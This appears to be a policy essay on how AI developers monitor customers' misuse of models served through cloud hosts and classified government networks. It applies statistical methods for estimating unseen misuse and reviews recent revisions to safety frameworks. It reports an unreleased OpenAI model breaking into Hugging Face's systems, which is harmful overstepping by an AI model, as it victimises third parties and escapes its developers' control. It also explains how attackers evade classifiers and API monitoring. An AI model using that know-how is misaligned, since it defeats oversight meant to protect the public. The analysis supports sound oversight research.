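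A security clearance doesn't by itself give anyone access to the logs. Anthropic also has employees with clearances, according to AIChief's summary of Ramasamy's declaration, and still couldn't read the department's prompts. To check compliance, a cleared employee would need permission to open the logs, enough context to recognise a forbidden use, and a way to report it to someone who could act.

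Secrecy would also limit what that employee could do after discovering misuse. They might stop some of it by adjusting a classifier or asking the department to investigate. But if the material was classified, they couldn't describe it to uncleared colleagues who investigate misuse on OpenAI's commercial services, and OpenAI couldn't include it in a threat-intelligence report. The rest of the company might therefore learn little about the misuse.

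The deal also seems inconsistent with the department's case against Anthropic. The department had warned that a vendor might interfere with a running model, which Anthropic couldn't do. OpenAI's safeguards presumably can interfere, at least by refusing requests. In her dissent in the D.C. Circuit, Judge Karen Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. A company in that position could struggle to use its safeguards against a request that the department insists is lawful.

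### Secrecy and inspection

The government has good reasons to keep developers out of classified logs. A prompt can reveal a target, an informant or a planned operation, and each additional reader is another person a foreign intelligence service could recruit or hack. A false alarm would also do more damage than it does to a business customer, who might lose access for a day, because it could cut off a military unit during an operation and get people killed.

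Officials also object to a company deciding which lawful operations may go ahead. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over how the military may lawfully use technology that a mission depends on. Amodei partly agreed, writing in February that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

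But most of these objections are to the power to interfere, which an inspector doesn't need. An inspector could read a sample of month-old logs without being able to stop or change the model. The objection about leaks still applies, though it is weaker for a cleared official working inside the network than for a company's staff outside it.

The strongest reason for inspection is that testing a model in advance can't show how people will use it. The department's tests may show that Claude answers an analyst's questions well, but they can't reveal that an analyst is spying on a neighbour or that a thief has an analyst's password. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, and even an honest user might not notice.

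Developers know best how their models fail, so they could recognise some problems that an agency would miss. An independent inspector, such as an agency's inspector general, would be better placed to judge whether a use was legal, and would have no commercial interest in the answer. The inspector might still need the developer's help to understand what the model had done.

As a compromise, the department could release monthly totals of Claude Gov's risk scores without showing Anthropic any prompts, but the totals would be hard to interpret. A team with legal authority to attack foreign networks could produce high scores every day, while an official misusing personal records might produce low ones. A sudden rise could also reveal that an operation was under way. Someone with clearance would have to read at least some of the prompts behind the scores to learn whether there was misuse.

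## What can be inferred from partly visible traffic

A developer that catches fewer misusers this year than last can't tell from that number alone whether misuse has fallen, because some of the people it used to catch may have moved to a cloud company's copy of the model. Statisticians have faced similar problems with epidemics, surgical accidents and hidden crimes, and some of their methods apply here.

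### What goes into a count of known cases

Suppose that *N* actors, meaning people or groups, are misusing a model, and that each uses only one service. A share *f* of them use developer-run services, where the developer catches each one with probability *d*₁. The others use host-run services, where the host catches each one with probability *d*₂. When the host catches someone, it tells the developer with probability *s*. On average, the developer will know of this many cases:

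*N* × [*f* × *d*₁ + (1 − *f*) × *d*₂ × *s*]

In an invented example, 100 actors misuse a model, 60 through the developer's own services and 40 through a host. The developer catches half of its 60, or 30. The host catches a fifth of its 40, or 8, and reports a quarter of those, or 2, to the developer. The developer therefore knows of 32 cases.

Now 20 of the actors move from the developer's service to the host's. The developer catches 20 of the 40 who stayed, and the host catches 12 of its 60 and passes on 3 of those to the developer. The developer's count falls by 28 per cent, to 23, although just as many people are misusing the model as before. They are also less likely to be caught, because the two companies together now catch 32 of them instead of 38.

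Other changes could produce the same fall:

| Situation | Actors | Share on developer-run services | Developer's detection rate | Known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60% | 50% | 32 |
| 20 actors move to the host | 100 | 40% | 50% | 23 |
| 28 actors give up | 72 | 60% | 50% | 23 |
| Actors get better at hiding | 100 | 60% | 35% | 23 |

In the second, third and fourth situations, a developer that sees 23 cases might conclude that misuse has fallen, but it has fallen only in the third.

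Better sharing would help somewhat. If the host told the developer about everything it found, the count would fall by 16 per cent, from 38 to 32, when the 20 actors moved. The count would stay at 38 only if the host were also as good as the developer at catching actors.

Outsiders don't have the numbers to apply the formula to a real company. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), a comparison of misuse detectors, notes that the researchers had no access to the in-house monitors of companies like Anthropic, and that nobody had published an evaluation of them. Even a developer can't easily measure *d*₁, because it doesn't know how many misusers it missed. It could have staff pose as misusers and count how many its monitors catch, but that would only measure how well the monitors detect tricks the staff thought of.

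### Flags and cases

The formula also assumes that every known case is real. Misuse is rare, so a count of automated flags can be mostly false alarms. Suppose one account in 10,000 is misusing a model, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of those accounts but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent ones. Among a million accounts, it would flag 99 that are misusing the model and 9,999 that are innocent.

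In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. These conversations aren't misuse, but the estimate shows that a developer can estimate how common a rare category is in traffic it can read. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change such figures significantly.

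A flag can also be correct even if little harm followed. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports that monitors flag a large share of users whose harmful request the model was about to refuse. Companies need to decide whether a refused attempt counts as a case before they compare their numbers.

### Bounds without assumptions

Suppose a developer knows the true misuse rate, *p*, among the accounts it can monitor. Let *c* be its *coverage*, here the share of all accounts using the model that it can monitor. The overall misuse rate is *c* × *p* if none of the hidden accounts are misusing the model, and *c* × *p* + (1 − *c*) if all of them are. Without further assumptions, the true overall rate could be anywhere between those two numbers.

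If a developer can see 60 per cent of accounts (*c*) and finds misuse in 0.1 per cent of those (*p*), the overall rate lies between 0.06 and 40.06 per cent. The upper limit assumes that every hidden account is misused. General knowledge about businesses makes that implausible, but the developer's own data can't rule it out. The width of the range is always 1 − *c*, the hidden share. Revenue figures for cloud sales can't supply *c*, because it has to count the same thing as *p*, in this case accounts.

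Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, applied this reasoning early in the pandemic. Illinois had tested about 0.5 per cent of its people by 6 April 2020, so without assumptions about the untested, the range for the infection rate was more than 99.5 percentage points wide. They then assumed that untested people were no more likely to have been infected than tested ones, which was easy to defend because people usually needed symptoms or contact with a patient to get a test. This narrowed the range to between 0.1 and 51.7 per cent. It was still wide largely because they allowed for up to 40 per cent of negative results being wrong.

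The same assumption would give the developer a much narrower range. If hidden accounts are no worse than visible ones, the overall rate is between 0.06 and 0.1 per cent. However, the argument for the assumption is weaker here than it was for COVID-19 tests. Doctors sent the people most likely to be infected for testing, but customers choose which service to use, and some may choose another host because it keeps no copies of their traffic.

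A weaker assumption limits how much the hidden accounts can differ from the visible ones. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) takes this approach to infections, with limits on how selective testing is and how many cases the test catches. If the developer assumed that the hidden rate was at most five times the visible one, the top of its range would be 0.26 per cent. A reader who thinks five is too high or too low can use another number.

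### When nobody finds anything

Anthropic found almost no misuse of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Such a result is more or less reassuring depending on how many accounts a company checked, which ones, and how well.

If a share *q* of accounts is misusing a model, the chance that *n* randomly chosen accounts include no misuser is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *q* is about 3/*n*, so the "rule of three" gives 3/*n* as the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval when a sample contains no cases. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons reporting no deaths from new endoscopic operations, provided they had more than 30 patients. A developer that checked 3,000 random accounts and found no misuse could say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent.

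That limit applies only to the group of accounts the sample was drawn from. If they were all on the developer's own service and coverage is 60 per cent, the overall rate could still be as high as 40.06 per cent, because all of the unseen accounts could be misusing the model. Checking 300,000 accounts instead of 3,000 would lower this only to 40.0006 per cent. *Missing data as data* notes, for example, that finding no reported burglaries among 99 per cent of a population is much better evidence that burglary is rare than finding none among 10 per cent.

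The rule also needs a correction when detectors miss cases. A review that catches only a fifth of misusers has, in effect, checked a fifth as many accounts, so the limit becomes 3/(*n* × *d*), where *d* is the detection rate. For 3,000 accounts, this raises the limit from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent. The length of observation matters too, because a check of one day's requests would probably miss a group that spread its work over a month. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends that when a study finds no cases, readers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

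A new service may have no misuse cases simply because few people use it yet. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on a Chinese system for identifying AI agents, commits in advance to calling a low or zero count of misuse investigations "genuinely ambiguous", because the system might be deterring people or might be too new or too little used to attract serious misuse.

Mistaking the upper limit for an estimate of the actual rate can lead to bad decisions. If reviewers find no misuse in 300 accounts on one host and in 3,000 on another, the limits are 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent. The first host looks ten times worse only because reviewers checked fewer of its accounts. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious limits can mislead in this way when people reuse them in later calculations. It recommends stating what else one knows, such as how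 often similar services have had trouble, and combining that with the data.

### When visible traffic can stand in for hidden traffic

A developer can reasonably estimate misuse in hidden accounts from visible ones if, among otherwise similar customers, the choice of service is unrelated to misuse. For example, two similar banks might use different services only because one already had an AWS contract and so bought Claude through Bedrock.

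If each type of customer misuses a model at the same rate on a host's service as on the developer's own, the developer can adjust for the mix of customers. Suppose the misuse rate on its own service is 0.2 per cent among consumers and 0.02 per cent among businesses, and it has equal numbers of each, so the average is 0.11 per cent. If 95 per cent of a host's customers are businesses, the best guess for the host is 0.029 per cent. The host would have to tell the developer its customer mix, but would not have to share any prompts.

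The adjustment corrects only for differences that someone has measured. A fraudster with a registered company would be placed in the "business" group, but might have chosen the host to avoid the developer. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) says that assuming missing cases resemble observed ones yields a single number, but that "the cost in credibility may be high".

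Cloud companies' business checks could well make the rate of misuse lower in hidden traffic than in visible traffic, but stolen accounts push it up. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes the theft and resale of companies' access to cloud and model services. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that the victims included financial, retail, technology and transport companies.

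*LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security* (Tredger, 2026) describes underground "LLM mixers" that pool stolen keys and sell access. One offers unlimited use for about $60 a month. Google's researchers linked it to an actor that made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. Somebody will notice a bill that large, but a mixer that spread its customers across many keys would be harder to detect. It would also make any count unreliable, because hundreds of people could share an account and a single person's requests could be spread over dozens of accounts. Many of the buyers may only want cheap coding help, so the size of this trade isn't a measure of dangerous use.

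People may also leave a service because its monitoring has improved, which criminologists would call displacement. Google suspects a China-linked espionage group, UNC6508, of running an openly released model inside cloud systems it had already broken into, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*. Techzine reports that the purpose was to evade the monitoring of commercial APIs. One group is weak evidence of how common this is. This group also went further than switching to another company's service, since no AI company was monitoring its copy of the model. If such a group had previously been misusing Claude, actual misuse of Claude would have fallen when it left, but its victims would have been no better off.

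Displacement is especially likely to mislead a developer that extrapolates from its own traffic. Suppose again that there are 100 actors, and that the developer has 60 per cent of all use and somehow knows that it catches exactly half of the misusers on its service. It finds 30, doubles that to 60, divides by 0.6 and correctly concludes that there are 100. After 20 of the actors on its service move to other services, it finds 20 and concludes that there are about 67. Ordinary customers haven't moved, so its share of use is still 60 per cent, but its share of misusers has dropped to 40 per cent. The more misusers its monitoring drives to other services, the further its estimate falls below the true total.

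### Sampling the hidden part

The most reliable remedy is to review a random sample of the hidden accounts. Suppose a host lets auditors review 3,000 of these accounts and they confirm misuse in six, a rate of 0.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.44 per cent. With coverage of 60 per cent and a visible rate of 0.1 per cent, the overall rate is then probably between 0.09 and 0.23 per cent. Without the sample, the range was 40 percentage points wide, so reviewing 3,000 hidden accounts would narrow it more here than reviewing any number of extra visible ones.

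This works only if auditors can sample from all of the host's accounts. If contracts forbid review of a tenth of them, those accounts count as unknown again, and the top of the overall range rises by nearly 4 percentage points.

Random samples also tend to miss very rare misuse. If one account in 100,000 is seeking help with a biological weapon, a sample of 3,000 has about a 3 per cent chance of including one. Veterinary officials face a similar difficulty in showing that a country's cattle are free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method. Officials choose a low infection rate, called the design prevalence, and calculate the chance that their testing would have found at least one case if the disease were that common.

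An auditor could do the same with misuse. For a design prevalence of 0.1 per cent and a review that catches half of misusers, the chance of finding at least one misuser in 3,000 accounts is 1 − 0.9995³⁰⁰⁰, or about 78 per cent. Raising the chance to 95 per cent would take about 6,000 accounts. A host that found no misuse would tell the public much more by publishing these numbers than by reporting only that it had found none.

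Veterinary officials also improve their chances of detecting disease by testing the herds most at risk. Auditors could likewise concentrate on new accounts or accounts with sudden jumps in volume. They would find more cases, but they couldn't treat the rate among those accounts as the rate for the whole service. To estimate the overall rate, they would need to record how likely each account was to be chosen and weight the results accordingly.

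### Overlap between two detectors

Another method, capture–recapture, needs no random sample. If two independent searches find *n*₁ and *n*₂ individuals, and *m* of them appear in both, the estimated total is *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*. Suppose a classifier finds 60 misusers on a service, a separate team of investigators finds 40, and 24 are on both lists. The team found 24 of the classifier's 60, or 40 per cent. If it also found 40 per cent of the misusers the classifier missed, its 40 cases are 40 per cent of the total, which is therefore 100.

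Researchers have already tried to infer the extent of online crime from partial data. *Fishing for phishes* (2007) compared two lists of phishing sites, fake pages that steal passwords, over 80 days. The lists captured about 40 per cent of the scams but 80 per cent of the blocks of internet addresses involved. Both figures may be right, but a company that reported only the second would seem to see twice as much of the problem. For AI misuse, the share of accounts a developer sees could differ just as much from the share of groups.

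*Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (2023) sets out three conditions the method depends on: the population doesn't change during the count, investigators can match individuals across lists, and everyone has the same chance of appearing on a given list. None of these holds for misusers, because developers ban them and they come back under new names, companies often can't tell that two accounts belong to one person, and careless people are easier to catch than careful ones.

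The estimate is usually too low when the same misusers are easier for both detectors to catch. Suppose there are 100 careless misusers and 100 careful ones, and each of two detectors independently catches 80 of the careless and 10 of the careful. Each list has 90 names, and about 65 are on both. The capture-recapture formula gives about 125 misusers (90 × 90 / 65) instead of 200, because both detectors mostly find the same careless people. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) describes the same problem in medical data, where death certificates and hospital records are both more likely to include the most severe cancers.

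Comparing a developer's list with a host's has the opposite problem of overestimating the total, because each company watches different traffic. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) gives an example of two lists that each contain half of the population but mainly cover different regions. Someone on the second list has only an 18 per cent chance of being on the first. For a population of 1,000, the simple formula would give nearly 2,800. If no misuser used both the developer's service and the host's, the lists would not overlap and the formula would divide by zero.

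Running two detectors on the same service would make more sense. On a host's service, the host's classifiers could produce one list of misusers, and firms that investigate break-ins and recover attackers' keys could produce the other. The two would have to work separately, because a tip from one to the other creates overlap between the lists that is unrelated to the number of misusers. OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about the Kenyan operator, for example, would have put the same case on both companies' lists.

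In the best-known modern use of these methods, the Home Office started with 2,744 potential victims of modern slavery on various organisations' lists and estimated in 2013 that the true number was between 10,000 and 13,000. The estimate became part of the strategy behind the Modern Slavery Act. Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, reanalysed the lists and found that a very small change in one technical setting could widen the estimated range from 10,000 to 15,000 to between 10,000 and 30,000. When they tested four versions of the method on groups of known size, the estimates tended to be somewhat low, but Binette and Steorts found the results encouraging overall.

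More data wouldn't settle which estimate to believe. In *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) explain that two models can fit the observed overlaps equally well and still give very different totals, because each makes a different untestable assumption about the people on no list. They recommend that researchers state this assumption and defend it from what they know about the case. Researchers who can't defend any assumption should publish no estimate.

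## How safety frameworks and their revisions use monitoring evidence

Developers publish *safety frameworks*, policies that set out which safeguards a model needs once it has certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised theirs since April 2025, mostly citing rivals, capability tests or changed views about what such a policy should contain. Misuse by customers isn't among the main reasons they have given, so gaps in monitoring undermine the revisions less than one might expect. The gaps matter more when a developer treats a lack of known misuse as evidence of safety, which Google DeepMind's framework explicitly allows.

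### Anthropic's lost clause on partners

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to document how its safeguards would work when a model ran in a partner's environment, which would presumably include a service such as Amazon Bedrock. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and has no such requirement.

The clause dealt with the difficulty of keeping safeguards consistent across platforms. In an October 2024 plan, still on its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) described four layers of protection: access controls, real-time text classifiers, slower monitoring afterwards, and jailbreak detection with a rapid response. A host can run the real-time classifiers itself, but the slower checks need someone to keep the text for a while, and AWS keeps none for older Claude models. Anthropic listed "maintaining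 cross-platform consistency" among the areas that needed more research.

Anthropic probably dropped the clause in version 3.0, a complete rewrite dated 24 February 2026, since its change logs for the four later versions don't mention it. Anthropic gives no specific reason in the current policy, but explains that it had found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid" and now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make about its risks. The clause was in one of those lists, so Anthropic may have dropped it along with the rest of the list. There is no evidence that hosts' withholding of data influenced the decision.

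Anthropic may still check partners' safeguards. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, must review "major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships)" for consistency with it. Anthropic must also publish a *risk report* every three to six months that assesses its models' risks and the strength of their safeguards. These reports cover all publicly deployed models, including Claude on Bedrock, so a thorough report should discuss the safeguards there. But Anthropic can comply without stating which services each safeguard runs on or what share of a model's use Anthropic itself monitors.

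The current policy's commitments on monitoring customers are fairly general. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, including classifiers, bug bounties (rewards for finding ways past them) and threat intelligence. It recommends that all developers restrict what their models will do or have "measures for quickly detecting and acting on Usage Policy violations". Its most ambitious promise about logs, an "eyes on everything" state, covers its own AI development, and it makes no comparable promise about logs of customers' use.

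Government use gets even less attention. Anthropic predicts that misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) may eventually become a danger inside governments. It also lists national security restrictions among its reasons for withholding parts of a risk report. The policy doesn't commit Anthropic to monitoring how an agency uses Claude, and the Defense Department case showed that Anthropic might be unable to keep such a commitment.

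Anthropic's safety policy requires extra analysis between risk reports in two situations, both involving a new model with greater capabilities or risks, so a serious misuse case doesn't by itself oblige Anthropic to reassess a model. If a case led Anthropic to change its safeguards, the next risk report would have to cover any noteworthy change. Anthropic says it used what it learned from every case in its September 2026 misuse report to strengthen its safeguards. Evidence from misuse cases seems to change the safeguards much more than the policy that governs them.

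### Google DeepMind's rule on past misuse

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines *critical capability levels*, the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Before releasing a model that has reached a level concerning misuse, the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable, and it can consider how often people have tried to misuse models of this kind. Version 3.1 (2026) states that safeguards "would not have to be so strong" if the data suggests that such attempts are unlikely. Version 3.0 (2025) contained the same rule.

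In April 2026 Google DeepMind extended the rule to more models by adding *tracked capability levels*, which mark a risk of significant rather than severe harm. It assesses safeguards at these levels in the same way. The only such level for misuse so far concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

It is reasonable to guard less against misuse that nobody attempts, but Google may not have the data to know whether anyone is attempting it. Gemini customers with a Master Agreement are mostly exempt from prompt logging, so an attempt by one of their employees, or by someone who stole one of their keys, might not be counted. The rule can also lead to stronger safeguards if the count is high. But unnoticed attempts can only lower the count, so gaps in monitoring make weaker safeguards more likely. A low count could also mean that the existing safeguards are deterring people,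 in which case weakening them would lead to more attempts.

Google can draw on its own logs, Mandiant's investigations of break-ins, and cases published by other developers. The framework doesn't specify which data would count or how rare attempts would have to be.

Google can also take the size of a release into account, because "small scale and private deployments may pose substantially less risk" than large or public ones. Such deployments have fewer potential misusers, but a private deployment can be the hardest kind to monitor, so Google might take longer to find out if it had underestimated the risk.

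Google DeepMind previously said that, after releasing a model, it might update its safeguards and the written case for the model's safety "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The new wording adds "information about incidents" as a possible reason for an update, and the company now says it tries to learn from its monitoring. In both versions, the company says only that it "may" make these updates. Google also used to promise to update the framework at least once a year, and now promises to review it. Its examples of sources for that review include research, test results and information from industry forums, but not misuse data.

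The framework has no separate rules for models that another company hosts. It treats governments as outside parties to consult or to warn about a dangerous model, not as customers whose use might need monitoring. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the new version as an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability.

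### OpenAI's shift from testing to monitoring

The first, trial version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gave a special team the job of monitoring and forecasting risks. The team was to report regularly to an internal advisory group and recommend changes.

OpenAI replaced that version in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) argued that safety would increasingly depend on "having the right real-world safeguards in place". Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI added categories for models that might copy themselves or hide their abilities, and stopped specifically testing how persuasive its models were. Recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said it would handle that risk by restricting political campaigning and lobbying in its terms of service and watching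 for violations after release.

This revision increased a developer's reliance on monitoring more clearly than any of the others. A test before release measures the model itself, so the result applies wherever the model later runs, while monitoring covers only the traffic that someone checks. If a political consultant used an OpenAI model on Azure to write thousands of fake letters from voters, OpenAI would depend on Microsoft to notice and tell it. OpenAI may still have been right to drop the tests if they were a poor guide to real harm.

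The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the new framework covers only specific, named threats, which must be plausible, measurable and severe, among other conditions. A harm that becomes visible only when many people use a model might not qualify.

OpenAI has since returned to manipulation in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. It lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four areas of risk, and has sections on detecting, investigating and reporting safety incidents and on changing the framework. OpenAI (2026) explains that the new document shows how its practices align with legal requirements, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

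### The stated reasons for each revision

The table sorts the revisions by the reasons the companies or news reports give. "Policy judgement" means a decision about what the rules should be that is not based on new evidence of harm.

| Revision | Stated reason | Type |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Sharper focus on the risks that matter most; allowance for rivals' releases | Policy judgement, competition |
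| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Current dangers don't warrant protection against sophisticated insiders | Policy judgement |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | Wider range of risks and a more refined assessment process | Policy judgement |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | A pause by one developer could leave the least careful in front; fixed lists were too rigid | Competition, policy judgement |
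| Anthropic 3.1 to 3.3, April and May 2026 | Clearer wording, more outside review, a better definition of one weapons threshold | Policy judgement |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | Protection of models against insiders and non-state attackers | Policy judgement |
| OpenAI's second framework, May 2026 | New legal requirements | Policy judgement |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | A threshold was hard to define; reports were hard to keep current at short notice | Policy judgement, cost in staff time |
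| OpenAI rewrite, under way in August 2026 | A new model's hacking ability; a break-in by another model | Capability tests, safeguard performance |

OpenAI's rewrite comes closest to a response to observed misuse. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had also concluded that another model, Astra, might have reached the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity. The break-in had a real victim, but it came from OpenAI's own model rather than from a customer. It is evidence about how well OpenAI contains its models, and better data from hosts wouldn't have changed that evidence.

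*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra computing cost of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. If OpenAI wanted hosts to monitor customers that thoroughly, someone would have to pay for the extra computing.

The biggest change in Anthropic's policy came in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had originally committed to halting development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

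This is a prediction about competitors. Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. A complete record of how people misuse Claude on every cloud service would do little to test the prediction. Information about what other developers would do if Anthropic stopped would be more useful.

Anthropic still makes some narrower promises. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay its work as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make such an argument, it will match their safeguards, delaying if necessary. Version 3.1 also made clearer that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances.

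On 30 November 2026, Anthropic used its freedom to pause releases. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development. This was a judgement about safeguards, and the stated reason does not mention a rise in misuse. A company that can choose whether to pause is still less predictable than one that has promised to do so.

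### The evidence in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026 and its second in August. The February report's section on known types of chemical and biological weapons has a heading for evidence about "highly effective universal jailbreaks" and how quickly Anthropic deals with them. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request.

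Partial visibility may be enough for this purpose. When it revised its policy in May 2025, Anthropic argued that the main danger from weapons of this kind was large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, most likely through a universal jailbreak. If a jailbreak spread that widely, some people would surely try it on Anthropic's own service, where the company's staff could find it. A small group that kept a jailbreak to itself and used it only on a host's service would be much harder to discover.

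Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues at length that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Part of the argument rests on "experience with prior Anthropic models", treating a history without severe misalignment as evidence that the newer models don't have it either. That experience can include only what people noticed and reported, and Anthropic might never hear about it if Claude misbehaved on a closed military network.

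However, Anthropic thinks most of these forms of misalignment are less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use of Claude than through its own use, which it can monitor directly. An appendix describes that monitoring. The traffic Anthropic can't see at hosts therefore weakens this part of the argument only slightly.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers didn't check any traffic on its human feedback platforms, where people rate or correct a model's answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each.

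According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists, Anthropic then raised its earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". It did so because of the missing safeguard, not because it had found that someone had misused the access. Anthropic failed to notice the gap for eleven months on platforms it used for its own training work. A similar gap on a host's systems could easily last as long, especially now that the policy no longer requires Anthropic to document the safeguards there.

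Anthropic sometimes uses a low case count as evidence that its safeguards work. In its September misuse report, it credited stronger safeguards for the near absence of misuse involving Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could probably see more of how these two models were used than it usually can, because Bedrock's and Google's terms both provided for sharing prompts with it at the time. But both models had been on sale for less than three months when the reporting period ended. The same claim would be weaker for Bedrock now that AWS has stopped sharing prompts.

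Readers may not be able to tell how much evidence a risk report leaves out. Anthropic allows itself to remove material to meet "contractual obligations with third parties", which could include its agreements with cloud companies. Since July 2026 it has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a short reason. At least 200 employees receive unredacted copies.

Outside reviewers can see more of the report than the public because they receive it with only legally necessary redactions. Anthropic asks them to publish their view of its reasoning and of whether the redactions were justified. Anthropic must get such a review only when a report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research and leaves out so much that the public can't judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request one at other times.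 A reviewer who asked what share of Claude's traffic Anthropic can monitor might get an answer that the public version omits.

### Where missing data weakens a decision

When a decision to loosen or redesign safeguards depends on what a model can do, a developer's limited view of how people use its models is a weak reason to hold off. Laboratory tests can establish a model's capabilities before it has any customers. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI concluded from further evaluations that Astra had reached the critical threshold. A model at that level, given suitable tools and access, can discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them largely on its own.

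In the *system cards* it published alongside Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic noted that it was becoming difficult to rule out that the models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It also wrote that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Logs of customers' misuse wouldn't have helped much with these assessments.

Hidden traffic can still matter to capability tests, because users sometimes get more out of a model than its testers did. Google DeepMind acknowledges that others "may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than it puts into assessing risk. Anthropic learned partly from the GTG-1002 group's sessions how much of a hacking campaign Claude could run by itself. Without those sessions, Anthropic might have had to rely on its own tests, which could have underestimated what Claude could do.

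The argument is strongest where a company cites rare misuse as a reason for weaker safeguards, as Google DeepMind's rule permits. To rely on a low count, Google would need either misuse data from the customers whose prompts it doesn't log or a good reason to think those customers resemble the rest. A similar objection applies to OpenAI's decision on persuasion, because OpenAI replaced a test of the model with monitoring that doesn't cover every service.

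Developers can reply that they don't need to count misuse, because *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately attack the safeguards, shows directly how hard those safeguards are to beat. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming system that the company compared with the bug bounties it ran against its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. Anthropic wanted the system to be at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the bounty hunters combined, and it declared that goal met in October, ahead of its January 2027 target.

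Red-teaming provides real evidence whoever hosts the model, provided the host runs the same classifier. Fable 5's classifiers apparently run on Bedrock, where they can decline a customer's request. But red-teaming can't show that a safeguard is switched on everywhere. Suppose a classifier stops 99 per cent of attacks in tests and runs on 90 per cent of a model's traffic. It would stop about 89 per cent of attacks if attackers chose their service at random. An attacker who knew which service lacked the classifier would go there, where the test result wouldn't apply. Anthropic could have had excellent red-teaming results throughout the eleven months when its feedback platforms had no biological classifiers.

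Red-teaming also can't measure how many people are trying to misuse a model, or what they do after they succeed. A developer needs some evidence from real use to decide which attacks its testers should imitate.

Hosts' own safeguards are the other possible source of independent evidence. Microsoft caught Storm-2139 without any known help from OpenAI, and AWS reviews flagged Fable traffic that Anthropic can't see. A developer could reasonably treat such monitoring as evidence of a model's safety if it knew how well the monitoring worked. Neither Anthropic's policy nor Google DeepMind's framework requires the company to find that out. Anthropic's old clause on partners' environments would at least have required it to ask its hosts which safeguards were running.

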